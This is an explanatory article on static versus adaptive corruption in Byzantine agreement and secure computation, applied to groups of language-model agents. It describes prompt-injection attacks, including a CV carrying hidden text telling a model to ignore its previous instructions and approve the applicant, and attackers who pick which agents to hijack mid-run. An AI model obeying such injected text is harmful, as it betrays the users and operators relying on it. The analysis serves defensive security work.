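# Static and adaptive corruption, and the prompt-injection attacker who chooses which agents to compromise

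## Agreement protocols, corruption and prompt injection: the basic definitions

An agreement protocol is a set of rules by which several parties, linked only by messages, reach a common decision even though an attacker controls some of them. Researchers have studied the problem since the early 1980s, at first for computer systems whose faulty parts send conflicting readings to the rest of the system. A proof that such a protocol works must make an assumption about when the attacker chooses which parties to corrupt. A static adversary chooses them before the run begins, while an adaptive adversary chooses them during the run, using what it has seen so far. Some protocols that work against a static adversary fail against an adaptive one.

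The assumption now also matters for groups of language-model agents. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a mail client and reading what they return. Anyone who can supply text that an agent reads may be able to redirect it, and an attacker who can also read the group's messages might target the most influential agents.

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) describes a typical group of this kind, in which the agents receive one task, exchange messages in ordinary language over several rounds, revise their decisions as they read, and end with a single collective outcome. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested such a group, with eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B and one to four hostile ones. The hostile agents mostly kept the group from settling on any value, and rarely got it to settle on an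 invalid one. Honest groups with no attacker also failed often, and larger groups did worse. The experiment covered one attack strategy and two sizes of one model family, so the rates may not carry over to other systems, but the theory has always distinguished between failing to agree and agreeing on an invalid value.

### Byzantine agreement and broadcast

Write *n* for the number of parties and *t* for the corruption budget, the largest number of them that the adversary may corrupt in one run. To corrupt a party is to take control of it, so that it may send anything from then on. In the standard version of the problem, which Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, use, each party starts with a bit, 0 or 1. A protocol solves Byzantine agreement if it meets three conditions:

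- **Termination:** every honest party stops and outputs a value.
- **Agreement:** all honest parties output the same value.
- **Validity:** if all honest parties started with the same value, they output that value.

Without validity the problem would be trivial, because the parties could agree by always outputting 0. The hostile agents in the Qwen experiment mainly disrupted termination.

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around a besieged city, some of them traitors. The paper reduces their problem to one with a single sender, now called broadcast, in which a commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander gave. If every general broadcasts an opinion this way and all apply the same majority rule to the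 results, they reach a common plan.

Broadcast is impossible among three generals with one traitor if they have only plain messages. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, and the traitor, Lieutenant 2, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 honestly reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants take different actions.

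The same impossibility extends to larger groups. If some protocol let 3*t* parties withstand *t* traitors, three generals could each simulate *t* of those parties and so withstand one traitor, which is impossible. Agreement among *n* parties with plain messages therefore requires *t* < *n*/3, so four parties can tolerate one traitor and ten can tolerate three. The hardest setting in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, with four hostile agents among twelve, is just outside this limit. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit for broadcast, because Lieutenant 2 can no longer misreport what the commander wrote. The limit does not depend on when the adversary chooses which parties to corrupt. Dufoulon and Pandurangan point out that it already applies to a static adversary that sees everything, even if the parties may toss coins.

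A Byzantine party need not be malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the term both to agents that an adversary steers and to agents that follow the protocol but give wrong answers, for instance through hallucination. The other agents cannot tell the two apart, so a group that relies on a proof for *t* Byzantine parties must count its own mistaken members towards *t*. The paper also counts Byzantine agents locally, as the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent has, which suits groups where not every agent communicates with every other.

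### Secure computation and the simulation test

Secure multiparty computation requires secrecy, which Byzantine agreement does not. The parties compute a function of their private inputs, and each learns its own output and nothing else. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, the parties should learn only who won and at what price, the highest bidder should win, and no bidder should be able to bid one dollar more than a rival whose bid is still secret.

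No one could be sure that a list of such requirements was complete, so cryptographers instead compare a protocol with an ideal world that has a trusted party nobody can corrupt. Everyone privately gives this party an input, and it computes the function and returns the outputs. An attacker in that world can lie about the inputs of the parties it controls and read their outputs, but can do little else. A real protocol is secure if, for every attacker on it, some attacker in the ideal world can bring about essentially the same result, meaning the same outputs for the honest parties and the same information for the attacker. Theorists call the ideal-world attacker a simulator, because it usually works by running the real attacker inside a mock-up of the protocol. Ran Canetti's *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* describes the aim as making the protocol "just as good"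 as using the trusted party.

If two people compare salaries and one enters a false figure, the protocol has not failed the test, because the same lie would have worked on the trusted party. The simulator must also use no more than about as much computing effort as the real attacker. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) shows why with a deliberately bad protocol. Two parties want to combine their secret numbers and learn only a scrambled version of the combination, where the scrambling is easy to do and very hard to undo. The protocol has them announce the numbers to each other. A simulator with unlimited computing power could undo the scrambling and recover the other party's number from the output alone, so the protocol would pass the test even though it reveals both secret numbers. Limiting the simulator's computing effort ensures that the protocol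 fails.

### Random, static and adaptive corruption

Attackers in this literature, and in the agent experiments that borrow from it, differ in how the corrupted parties are chosen. Under random placement, they are chosen at random before the run. Many experiments use this assumption, which is the weakest of the three. Under static corruption, the adversary picks any parties, up to *t*, but must fix its choice before the run begins. Under adaptive corruption, it picks them during the run, one at a time if it wishes, based on what it has seen.

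Let *p*(*C*) be the probability that the protocol fails when the attacker controls the set of parties *C* and uses them as effectively as possible. An experiment with random placement estimates the average of *p*(*C*) over all sets of the chosen size. A static proof bounds the largest *p*(*C*) over all sets within the corruption budget, so it also bounds that average if the chosen size is within the budget. An adaptive proof bounds the failure probability for every rule that chooses the next victim based on the messages so far. Fixing the set beforehand is a rule that ignores the messages, so an adaptive bound also covers static corruption.

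How far apart the three lie depends on the protocol. Take ten agents, a budget of three, and a protocol in which the answer of one coordinator decides everything. The attacker ends up holding the coordinator with these probabilities:

| | Random placement | Static corruption | Adaptive corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the coordinator before the run | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| The protocol draws the coordinator by lot during the run | 30% | 30% | 100% |

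Static corruption can be carefully targeted. Canetti, Feige and colleagues define the static set as arbitrary but fixed before the computation starts, so a static proof has to hold for the worst possible set. An attacker who studies the organisation chart of a group of agents and, before the computation starts, compromises the agent whose summary all the others read is a static attacker. Any protocol with a static proof withstands this attack, up to *t* victims. We learn little about this attack from experiments that place the compromised agents at random.

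It also doesn't matter much when the attacker learns the chart. Suppose it starts without the chart and works out the reporting lines from intercepted messages halfway through the run. If those lines were in place before the run, the agents it chooses to compromise form one of the sets that the static proof covers, and compromising them late gives the attacker no more than controlling them from the start would have.

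A protocol needs a proof of security against adaptive corruption when it becomes clear only during the run which parties have influence. The protocol may draw a committee, a small group that decides for all, or name a leader whose proposal the others vote on. One party's vote may turn out to decide the result. Another case is probably a language-model agent whose argument persuades the others in the second round. A static attacker must choose which parties to corrupt before the run, when none of this can be known, so it can only guess. Canetti, Feige and colleagues illustrate the difference between static and adaptive attackers with a dealer who splits a secret among a few randomly drawn parties and then announces their names.

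Dufoulon and Pandurangan note that an adaptive adversary is no stronger than a static one against deterministic agreement protocols, because the whole execution is determined at the start. This result assumes that the adversary knows the full state of the network. When the parties hold secret inputs, as in secure computation, even a deterministic protocol can reveal information that helps an adaptive adversary choose whom to corrupt. Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues prove this with a three-party example in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* (2001). Dufoulon and Pandurangan's result seldom applies to groups of language-model agents, because their replies usually involve random sampling and an outsider rarely knows in advance everything they will read.

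The adaptive model had a practical motive from early on. An adversary who corrupts a party also gets whatever that party still remembers, so Beaver and Haber's 1992 work on adaptive adversaries assumed that honest parties reliably erase their old records. Canetti, Feige and colleagues dropped that assumption in 1996. Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues describe the threat in terms that still mostly apply: hackers, viruses and insiders break into machines during a computation, guided by partial information they have already gathered. They also concede that static security is considerably easier to define and prove, which helps explain why so many protocols have only a static proof.

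Some proofs add assumptions about how fast the adversary can act within a round, such as whether it reads the honest parties' messages before sending its own, or can corrupt a sender before that sender's message arrives. Ostrovsky and Yung introduced the mobile adversary in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991). This adversary can also leave one party and corrupt another, so it may corrupt every party over time while controlling only a limited fraction of them at once.

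### Other uses of "adaptive" and "static"

In machine learning, "adaptive" has another sense. It usually describes a defence-aware attack, one rewritten to get past a known defence. Security researchers also use it for an attacker who repeatedly tries a prompt and rewrites it based on the result. To avoid this overlap, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) coined the separate terms "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive". PIPETTE is a method for training agents to resist injected instructions, and its iterative attackers may send hundreds of queries to one agent on one task.

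Neither usage concerns how an attacker chooses among several parties. A defence-aware attacker can target a victim it chose a month ago, and an adaptive adversary in the cryptographic sense can send the same stock prompt to whichever agent has just become leader. "Static" is misleading in the same way, since a static attack in PIPETTE's evaluation places text written beforehand, without querying the agent. So a report that a defence for agents "withstands adaptive attacks" normally concerns the wording of attacks on a single agent. It doesn't establish whether the defence works when the attacker waits to see which of ten agents matters.

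### Prompt injection as a form of corruption

Most of these attacks work by prompt injection, which means giving a language model instructions that override those it should follow. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the system will read later, and the attack often harms the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form when most researchers assumed that the user was doing the prompting.

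*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this weakness.

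Whether an agent hijacked by such a text counts as corrupted depends on how strictly the term is defined. In the proofs, the adversary learns everything a corrupted party knows and controls everything it sends. A prompt injector gains less. The attacker in *CounterSteer* (2026), a work on defending single agents, controls only the content that tools return, and cannot change the designer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions or the model's settings. *CounterSteer* counts an agent as compromised when it calls a tool of the attacker's choosing with the attacker's content, or puts that content into a targeted field of an otherwise legitimate call. It does not count injected text that merely leaks into some other call. NIST notes that a hijacked agent may also carry out the attacker's task in addition to the user's, and so still appear useful.

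When applying a proof, the sensible convention is to treat an agent as corrupted from the moment it follows injected instructions. A Byzantine party may do anything, including following the attacker's instructions only partly, so a protocol that withstands *t* Byzantine parties also withstands *t* injected agents. The converse does not follow, because an attack that breaks the protocol in theory may require full control of each corrupted party, including exactly when it lies, which an attacker might not be able to get by planting text.

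Targeting an agent also does not corrupt it unless the attack succeeds, and the budget *t* counts only successful attacks. Experimenters report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker reached its stated goal. This rate can be low. Iterative attacks against models trained with PIPETTE succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

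*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) stresses that the attacker need not be in contact with the agent when it acts, because the agent can act on text planted earlier. Text planted before the run for a particular agent to find is static corruption at most. If the attacker cannot tell which agent will open the page containing the text, the result is closer to random placement. For adaptive corruption, the attacker must observe something of the run, choose a victim, and get new text to that agent while its decision still counts.

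Prompt injection can also push the number of corrupted agents past the budget *t*. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that the share of compromised agents can grow during operation as malicious prompts spread between agents. It concludes that classical guarantees do not apply to such networks, because they assume a fixed and known number of Byzantine parties. This conclusion seems too strong, since the proofs assume only an upper limit, and the adaptive model lets the number rise towards that limit during a run. The guarantees do stop applying once the number passes *t*, which can happen quickly with agents. If ten agents built on the same model all read the same poisoned document, it may corrupt all ten, and then it makes no difference when, or even whether, the attacker chose them.

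## Proofs in secure computation: protocols safe against static but not adaptive corruption

The first known protocol that is safe against static but not adaptive corruption comes from Canetti, Feige and colleagues. In it, a dealer distributes shares of a secret and then names the holders.

### A secret shared among parties who are then named

Suppose a dealer chooses 10 of 100 other parties at random to hold shares of a secret. The dealer gives nine of them a random number each, and gives the tenth whatever number makes all ten add up to the secret. The addition wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret. Any nine shares together also reveal nothing, but all ten reveal the secret. The dealer then publishes the list of shareholders.

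A static attacker with a budget of 33 must choose which parties to corrupt before the draw. On average, 3.3 of the ten shareholders will be among them, too few for the attacker to learn anything about the secret. The chance that it holds all ten is (33/100) × (32/99) × … × (24/91), or about 5 in a million. This is the same whichever 33 parties it picks, because the draw is uniformly random. An adaptive attacker needs only ten of its 33 corruptions, because it waits for the list of shareholders, corrupts everyone on it and gets the secret every time.

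In the original example, the number of shareholders is the square root of the budget, so the static attacker's chance shrinks rapidly as the group grows. With 10,000 parties, a budget of 3,333 and 57 shareholders, that chance is below one in 10²⁷. Small groups get much less protection. If the dealer picks three of ten agents and the attacker can corrupt three, a blind guess has a 1 in 120 chance of success.

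The adaptive attacker's whole advantage comes from the announcement. Without it, an attacker who corrupts parties one at a time learns only whether each new victim holds a share. This gives no hint about where the other shares are, so the attacker's chance stays at 5 in a million. This assumes the attacker can't see who receives messages from the dealer. If it can, it may not need the announcement, even if it can't read the messages. Agreement protocols that let a small committee decide for everyone have a similar weakness once the attacker knows who the members are.

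### Two bits sent one after the other

The attacker in the dealer example is passive, meaning it only reads what its victims hold while they keep following the protocol. An active attacker can also make its victims send false messages. For active attackers, Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues give a protocol with only three parties and two messages that is secure against static but not adaptive corruption.

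A sender D has two secret bits, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The receivers R1 and R2 have no inputs of their own. R1 should learn *s*₁ and R2 should learn *s*₂. The attacker may corrupt D and R1 but not R2. The protocol is the obvious one:

1. D sends *s*₁ to R1.
2. D sends *s*₂ to R2.
3. Each receiver outputs the bit it received.

This protocol is secure against static corruption because a simulator can exactly reproduce every static attack in the ideal world with its trusted party. If the attacker controls D from the start, the simulator takes the two bits the attacker chooses to send and passes them to the trusted party. If the attacker also controls R1, the simulator does the same, although only the bit for R2 matters. If the attacker controls only R1, the simulator receives *s*₁ from the trusted party as R1's output and shows it to the attacker as D's message.

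An adaptive attacker can corrupt R1 at the start and read *s*₁. If *s*₁ is 0, it does nothing more. If *s*₁ is 1, it corrupts D before the second message goes out and sends R2 a 0.

| *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Does the attacker corrupt D? | Output of R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 |

No simulator can reproduce this table. In the ideal world, D hands both bits to the trusted party at the same time, and until then nobody else learns anything about them. To make R2 output 0 when both bits are 1, the simulator has to corrupt D before D hands them over, without knowing anything about the bits. Let *q* be the probability that it does so, which is the same whether both bits are 1 or both are 0. The real attacker always corrupts D in the first case and never in the second. The comparison between the two worlds includes which parties are corrupted,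 so the simulator is wrong with probability at least 1 − *q* in the first case and at least *q* in the second. One of these is at least one half, however much computing power the simulator has.

The practical harm is smaller than the failed proof might suggest. A static attacker who controlled D and R1 from the start could produce the same outputs for R2 in all four rows. The adaptive attacker gains only the option of not corrupting D when *s*₁ is 0. If the four combinations are equally likely, it corrupts D in half the runs instead of all of them. Corrupting D less often could matter in practice, where an attempted break-in may fail or expose the attacker. Suppose a coordinating agent instructs one worker and then another. An attacker who has hijacked the first worker can read its instructions, then decide whether to attack the coordinator before it instructs the second.

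### The committal round

According to Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues, the failure occurs because the protocol reveals *s*₁ while D can still change *s*₂. If D had been bound to both bits before R1 learned either, the attacker would have corrupted D too late to change anything.

A protocol can rule this out with a committal round, a fixed round by which every party's input is settled. The protocol must come with a rule that computes each party's input from the messages that party has sent and received up to that round. The party can't change its input later, and the attacker learns the outputs only after the committal round. D could meet the condition by first sending its bits in sealed form and opening them later. Many established protocols meet it by splitting every input into shares at the start.

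Dodis, Micali and Rogaway define secure computation so that a protocol must have a committal round and the simulated run must match the real one exactly, with no limit on the simulator's computing time. Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues prove, to their surprise, that static and adaptive security are equivalent under this definition. The result holds for active and passive attackers and for any number of parties.

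The proof replaces the adaptive attacker with a family of static ones, one for each set of parties the adaptive attacker might corrupt. Each static attacker controls its set from the start, but lets each member behave honestly until the adaptive attacker would have corrupted it. If the adaptive attacker tries to corrupt a party outside the set, the static one stops. By assumption, a simulator can match each static attacker perfectly.

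Now suppose the adaptive attacker corrupts its first victim, party 7. The simulator looks for a simulated run in which a static attacker controlled party 7 from the start and which agrees with everything the adaptive attacker has seen so far. It then continues from that run. Such a run always exists because the static simulation is exact, although finding it may take an impossibly long search. The simulator never has to revise the inputs, because the committal round has already fixed them.

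Neither example contradicts this theorem. The two-bit protocol reveals an output before D is bound to both inputs. The dealer's protocol doesn't meet the exact-match requirement, since even a static attacker has a 5-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

### Passive attackers and small groups

Most work on secure computation uses definitions without a compulsory committal round. For one of these, Canetti's, the answer depends mainly on whether the attacker is active:

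| Attacker and group | Does static security imply adaptive security? |
|---|---|
| Active attacker, three or more parties | No |
| Passive attacker, few parties | Yes |
| Passive attacker, many parties, exact simulation, no limits on computing power | Yes |
| Passive attacker, many parties, all other settings | No, in some settings under standard cryptographic assumptions |

"Few" means that the number of parties grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of the security parameter, which measures things such as key length. The result for few parties also does not cover corruptions after the protocol has ended, which Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues argue are unimportant in this setting.

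They explain why group size matters with a card game. A passive attacker loses nothing by waiting until the protocol is over to corrupt parties, so each party's records can be treated as a face-down card. The attacker turns over one card at a time, choosing each based on what it has already read. The adaptive simulator starts with blank cards, and for any fixed set of them it can use the static simulator to fill in realistic contents.

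A working simulator keeps printing new contents for the turned cards until those contents would have led the attacker to turn exactly those cards. A naive simulator would print contents for the cards turned so far, see which card the attacker would turn next, turn that one too and start again with fresh contents. It can end up with a set of cards that the attacker would never have turned, because the fresh contents might not have led the attacker to make the earlier choices.

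With exact static simulation, this method's expected running time grows in proportion to the number of sets of parties the attacker could corrupt. With ten parties and a budget of three, there are 176 such sets, which a computer can handle easily. With a hundred parties and a budget of 33, there are more than 10²⁶.

A static proof is not enough for groups of language-model agents, even though they are usually small, because the result for small groups covers only passive attackers. An agent that follows injected instructions may send whatever the attacker wants, which makes the attacker active, and for active attackers static and adaptive security differ when there are three or more parties. The small-group result is relevant to an attacker who only reads the memories of compromised agents and leaves their behaviour unchanged.

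### Why adaptive proofs are hard

Many protocols have no proof of adaptive security, even though nobody knows of an adaptive attack on them. The difficulty is usually that the simulator has to invent honest parties' messages without access to their inputs, then show a party's memory if the attacker corrupts it. A static attacker fixes from the start whose memory the simulator will have to show, but an adaptive attacker could later corrupt any party.

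When the attacker corrupts a party P, the simulator receives P's true input and must immediately produce a complete memory for P, including P's random choices. This memory must be consistent with the input and with every message the simulator has already sent on P's behalf.

Encryption makes this harder. On an open network, the attacker sees the encrypted messages between honest parties. The simulator doesn't know what these messages should contain, so it encrypts zeros. This works against a static attacker, who never sees the honest parties' keys. An adaptive attacker may corrupt P later and inspect how P produced each message. If P's true input means that one of the messages should have contained a 1, the simulator must pass off its encryption of 0 as an encryption of 1. In standard encryption, no ciphertext can be both. We can therefore prove that any protocol secure over private channels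 stays secure against static attackers when its messages are encrypted, but the usual proof fails for adaptive attackers.

### Secure erasure and non-committing encryption

One solution is erasure, which Beaver and Haber assumed and Feldman proposed independently. At the end of each round, every party deletes the information it used to encrypt and decrypt. An attacker who later corrupts the party finds nothing that could contradict the simulator's dummy messages, so known methods are enough to prove security against adaptive corruption.

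No outsider can check whether a party has erased something. Canetti, Feige and colleagues point out that operating systems often mark memory as free without overwriting it, or take snapshots of it in case of errors. Someone could also attach a device that copies every memory location the protocol uses, without understanding the protocol. Language-model agents seem a poor fit for proofs that assume erasure, since they normally work from a running transcript of what they have read and written, and their operators often keep logs.

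Canetti, Feige and colleagues therefore looked for a method that works even if the parties keep everything, and called it non-committing encryption. To encrypt a bit, a party combines it with a random string. In standard encryption, no ciphertext can come from both 0 and 1, but in non-committing encryption a few can, each with a different random string for each bit. Honest parties almost never generate such a ciphertext, so decryption still works. The simulator deliberately generates them as its dummy messages. When the attacker corrupts P, the simulator shows the string that fits P's true input. The attacker cannot feasibly distinguish these ciphertexts from ordinary ones.

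This method lets the parties compute any function securely against an adaptive attacker who corrupts fewer than a third of them, and standard techniques raise the limit to just under half. Canetti, Feige and colleagues base the encryption on the same mathematical assumptions as RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used public-key techniques. Hirt, Liu-Zhang and Maurer (2021) note in *Adaptive Security of Multi-Party Protocols, Revisited* that the method substantially reduces efficiency.

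Non-committing encryption only lets a simulator imitate what the attacker sees. An attacker who corrupts P can still read P's old messages, because they remain in P's memory. Erasure can offer more practical protection, because a party that has deleted its old keys and messages can't reveal them.

No comparable remedy exists for parties that secretly depart from the protocol. Canetti, Feige and colleagues also consider parties that choose their random numbers in their own way but whose outward behaviour passes every test. The standard method of proof uses a simulator that treats the attacker as a black box. If parties may choose their random numbers this way, that method cannot establish adaptive security for any non-trivial protocol, even over perfectly private channels, unless a trusted dealer helps to set it up.

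### A simulator that exists but takes too long

*Static vs. Adaptive Security in Perfect MPC* (Asharov, Cohen and Shochat, 2022) shows that, for some perfectly secure protocols, the adaptive simulator must use far more computing time than the attacker. Perfectly secure protocols have no chance of error and resist attackers with unlimited computing power. Many cryptographers had long believed that static and adaptive security were the same for these protocols. Earlier equivalence results supported this belief, but their adaptive simulator could also need far more computing time than the attacker.

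In the protocol, several parties add up secret numbers. Each party hides its number as the value at zero of a polynomial and sends every other party one point on that polynomial. Each party then adds up the points it receives and publishes the sum. The published sums determine the combined polynomial, whose value at zero is the total. Unusually, each party generates the random coefficients of its polynomial by passing its coin tosses through a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is hard to undo, instead of using the tosses directly.

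A static simulator can toss the coins for an honest party, scramble them and send the resulting points. An adaptive simulator has a problem when the attacker corrupts that party after receiving its points. The simulator then learns the party's input and can easily find a curve that fits the input and the points, but it must also show the coin tosses that led to this curve, which requires undoing the scrambling.

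Asharov and colleagues prove, for a passive attacker, that an efficient adaptive simulator could be used to break the one-way permutation. They choose a scrambled string, arrange the party's input so that this string is one possible explanation of the points, and ask the simulator for the coin tosses. With *n* parties, the simulator's answer corresponds to the chosen string with probability 1/(*n* + 1)². For 15 parties that is 1 in 256, whereas a blind guess at the 56-bit string would succeed about once in 7 × 10¹⁶ tries. The gap widens as the group grows, so if one-way permutations exist, there is no efficient adaptive simulator.

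This does not mean that the attacker learns anyone's secret number, because a simulator with unlimited computing power can still explain everything the attacker sees. In that sense, the protocol remains adaptively secure. The problem appears when someone uses the protocol in a larger system, for example one that replaces the private channels with encrypted ones. The encryption is secure only against attackers with limited computing power, so a simulator with unlimited power could break it, and the usual proof that the protocol and the encryption are secure together no longer works.

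### Missing proofs and actual attacks

The same paper also supplies a missing proof for the 1988 protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (BGW), one of the best known in the field. In BGW, parties split their inputs into shares, compute on the shares and combine the results. Damgård and Nielsen had already given an efficient adaptive simulator for passive attackers, but only for computations in which every output comes directly from a multiplication.

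Asharov and colleagues remove this restriction. Their simulator always keeps shares ready for exactly *t* parties, including some that the attacker has not yet corrupted. If the attacker corrupts a party outside this group, the simulator puts that party in the place of an uncorrupted member. It quickly finds matching shares for the new member by solving linear equations. The proof covers passive attackers who corrupt fewer than half the parties. If the function is linear, such as a sum, it also covers those who corrupt any number short of all of them. Asharov and colleagues expect the proof to extend to active attackers but have not shown this. The protocol did not change, so the earlier lack of a general efficient proof did not indicate a weakness in it.

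A protocol can even lose its adaptive proof when a seemingly harmless step is added. Suppose each party in an adaptively secure protocol starts by publishing its input under a seal that reveals nothing about the input and that nobody ever opens. The attacker learns nothing new from the sealed inputs, but the simulator has to publish a sealed value for each honest party before it knows that party's input. If the attacker later corrupts the party, the simulator has to open this value to the true input, which it can't do with an ordinary seal.

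Hirt and colleagues call this the commitment problem and propose a weaker definition that avoids it. It gives a separate guarantee for each set of parties, which lasts while every party in the set stays honest. The attacker still chooses its victims during the run, but the simulator for a given set stops as soon as the attacker corrupts one of its members, so it never has to explain the past messages of a party whose input it did not know.

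This weaker definition still rejects both the dealer's protocol and the two-bit protocol, because an attacker can learn the dealer's secret while the dealer remains honest, and can interfere with R2's output while R2 remains honest. But Hirt and colleagues show that two well-known protocols meet the definition without non-committing encryption. One is a 2001 protocol by Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen for groups with an honest majority. The other is a variant of a 2002 protocol by Canetti, Lindell, Ostrovsky and Sahai. This variant works even if most parties are corrupt, and had previously been proven secure only against static corruption.

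## Proofs in Byzantine agreement: fault thresholds, committees and leaders under adaptive corruption

Adaptive corruption weakens Byzantine agreement less than it weakens secure computation. A deterministic agreement protocol, one without coin tosses, withstands an adaptive adversary whenever it withstands a static one. Such protocols exist for any number *t* < *n*/3 of corrupted parties among *n*, so adaptive corruption does not lower the number that agreement can tolerate. But they are slow and need many messages. Faster protocols toss coins, often to give a few parties a special role, and an adaptive adversary can wait to see who those parties are and then corrupt them.

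### Why deterministic protocols lose nothing

Suppose an adaptive adversary makes a deterministic protocol fail on certain inputs. Those inputs, the protocol and the adversary's strategy determine the whole run, so it can be computed in advance, including whom the adversary corrupts and when. A static adversary can therefore corrupt the same parties before the run and have each behave honestly until the adaptive adversary would have corrupted it. The honest parties receive the same messages, so the protocol fails in the same way. If the adaptive adversary's strategy is randomized, at least one outcome of its random choices causes the failure, and the static adversary can use that outcome.

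This static adversary must know everyone's inputs. The argument still works for agreement and validity, because a proof of either property must hold for every combination of inputs, including the one the adversary planned for. It fails when the inputs are secret, as in the two-bit protocol, which also has no coin tosses.

Groups of language-model agents could use this equivalence even though their replies are random. Suppose each agent settles on an answer, and ordinary software then runs a deterministic agreement protocol with those answers as inputs. From that point on, an attacker gains nothing by choosing its victims late, provided it corrupts no more than *t* agents in total. The proof does not cover the discussion that led to the answers.

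Deterministic protocols need at least *t* + 1 rounds, a well-known lower bound cited by Dufoulon and Pandurangan. *From Few to Many Faults* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) cites another lower bound, of order *t*² messages. With ten parties and *t* = 3, these bounds amount to four rounds and a handful of messages. With 10,000 parties and *t* = 3,333, they amount to 3,334 rounds and millions of messages, which is why designers of large networks such as cryptocurrencies look for shortcuts.

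### A committee that everyone can see

Chan, Pass and Shi (2018), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine Agreement without Erasures*, describe the usual shortcut. The protocol draws a small committee at random, its members run an agreement protocol, and everyone else adopts the answer that most members report.

In a protocol with 100 parties, a committee of nine is drawn at random, and the adversary can corrupt up to 20 parties. A static adversary has to choose its 20 victims before the draw, and it gets at least five of the nine seats about 1.5% of the time. An adaptive adversary waits until the committee is known and then corrupts five members. It can have them report 0 to half of the other parties and 1 to the rest, so that those parties disagree. It can still corrupt 15 more parties, enough to do the same to three more committees.

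The 1.5% figure covers only outright majorities. If the members use plain messages to reach agreement, three corrupted members out of nine are too many, and a static adversary gets at least three seats in about 26% of draws. Committees therefore need to be fairly large even against static corruption. With 10,000 parties, 2,000 corruptions and a committee of 45, a static adversary's chance of getting a majority falls to about 3 in a million. An adaptive adversary can get that majority every time with only 23 of its 2,000 corruptions.

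An announced committee is safe if it is large enough that the adversary can't corrupt too many of its members. In the example with 100 parties, a committee would need 41 members to keep an honest majority after 20 corruptions, and 61 to stay within the one-third limit, so it would no longer be small.

Constantinescu and colleagues get around this by using many overlapping committees, which a fixed rule assigns without coin tosses. Each party belongs to on the order of log *n* committees, and the adversary cuts a party off only if it corrupts someone in every one of that party's committees. Even an adversary who studies the assignment before choosing *f* victims can cut off at most a constant multiple of *f* parties. The proof shows that a good assignment exists but not how to build it, and the known constructions need somewhat more messages.

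### A leader whose turn is predictable

A corrupted leader usually does less harm than a corrupted committee, because the other parties still vote on its proposal. Suppose a value needs 67 votes out of 100. Any two groups of 67 voters have at least 34 members in common, so if the adversary has corrupted no more than 33 parties, at least one honest party belongs to both. Honest parties vote only once per round, so two different values can't both get 67 votes. A corrupted leader can stay silent or send different proposals to different parties, but this usually only wastes its turn.

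An adaptive adversary can delay the first honest leader by many turns if the order of leaders is public. Suppose a protocol with 100 parties draws a random order at the start of the run and publishes it. If a static adversary has already corrupted 20 parties, the first honest leader comes on average at turn 1.25. An adaptive adversary limited to 20 corruptions can corrupt each leader just before its turn, so the first honest leader comes at turn 21.

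This difference disappears if the parties take turns in numerical order, because a static adversary then knows the order beforehand and can corrupt parties 1 to 20.

*A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (Dryja, Liu and Narula, 2020) describes this attack on HotStuff, a protocol that reduces the number of messages by having one leader collect the votes. An adversary who keeps corrupting the leader can delay HotStuff for at least *n*/3 rounds. The number of messages then grows with the square of *n*, which using a leader was meant to prevent.

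One remedy is to draw a new leader every round and reveal its identity too late for the attacker to corrupt it before it speaks. Each leader is then corrupted with a probability of at most 20%, and the average wait returns to 1.25 turns. *How Much Public Randomness Do Modern Consensus Protocols Need?* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues) studies protocols that draw randomness from a beacon, a source that publishes a fresh random string every round. It shows that a beacon allows agreement in a constant expected number of rounds under adaptive corruption, with only a few parties speaking in each round.

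They also prove that the beacon must supply more than order log *n* random bits over the whole run. With fewer bits, an adversary could guess all of them in advance with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in *n*, which is too high for a security proof. An adversary who guesses correctly knows every future speaker. If *k* parties speak per round, the adversary can then silence the protocol for about *t*/*k* rounds. An adversary who can block a new set of parties each round without using up a budget could silence it forever.

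### Round counts when the adversary sees everything

Theorists have measured the effect of adaptive corruption most precisely in the full-information model. The adversary in this model has unlimited computing power and sees every message, every party's memory and every coin toss through the current round. Encryption is useless against this adversary, but it can't predict future tosses. The table gives the number of rounds up to a constant factor.

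| | Rounds | Rounds if *t* is a fixed share of *n* |
|---|---|---|
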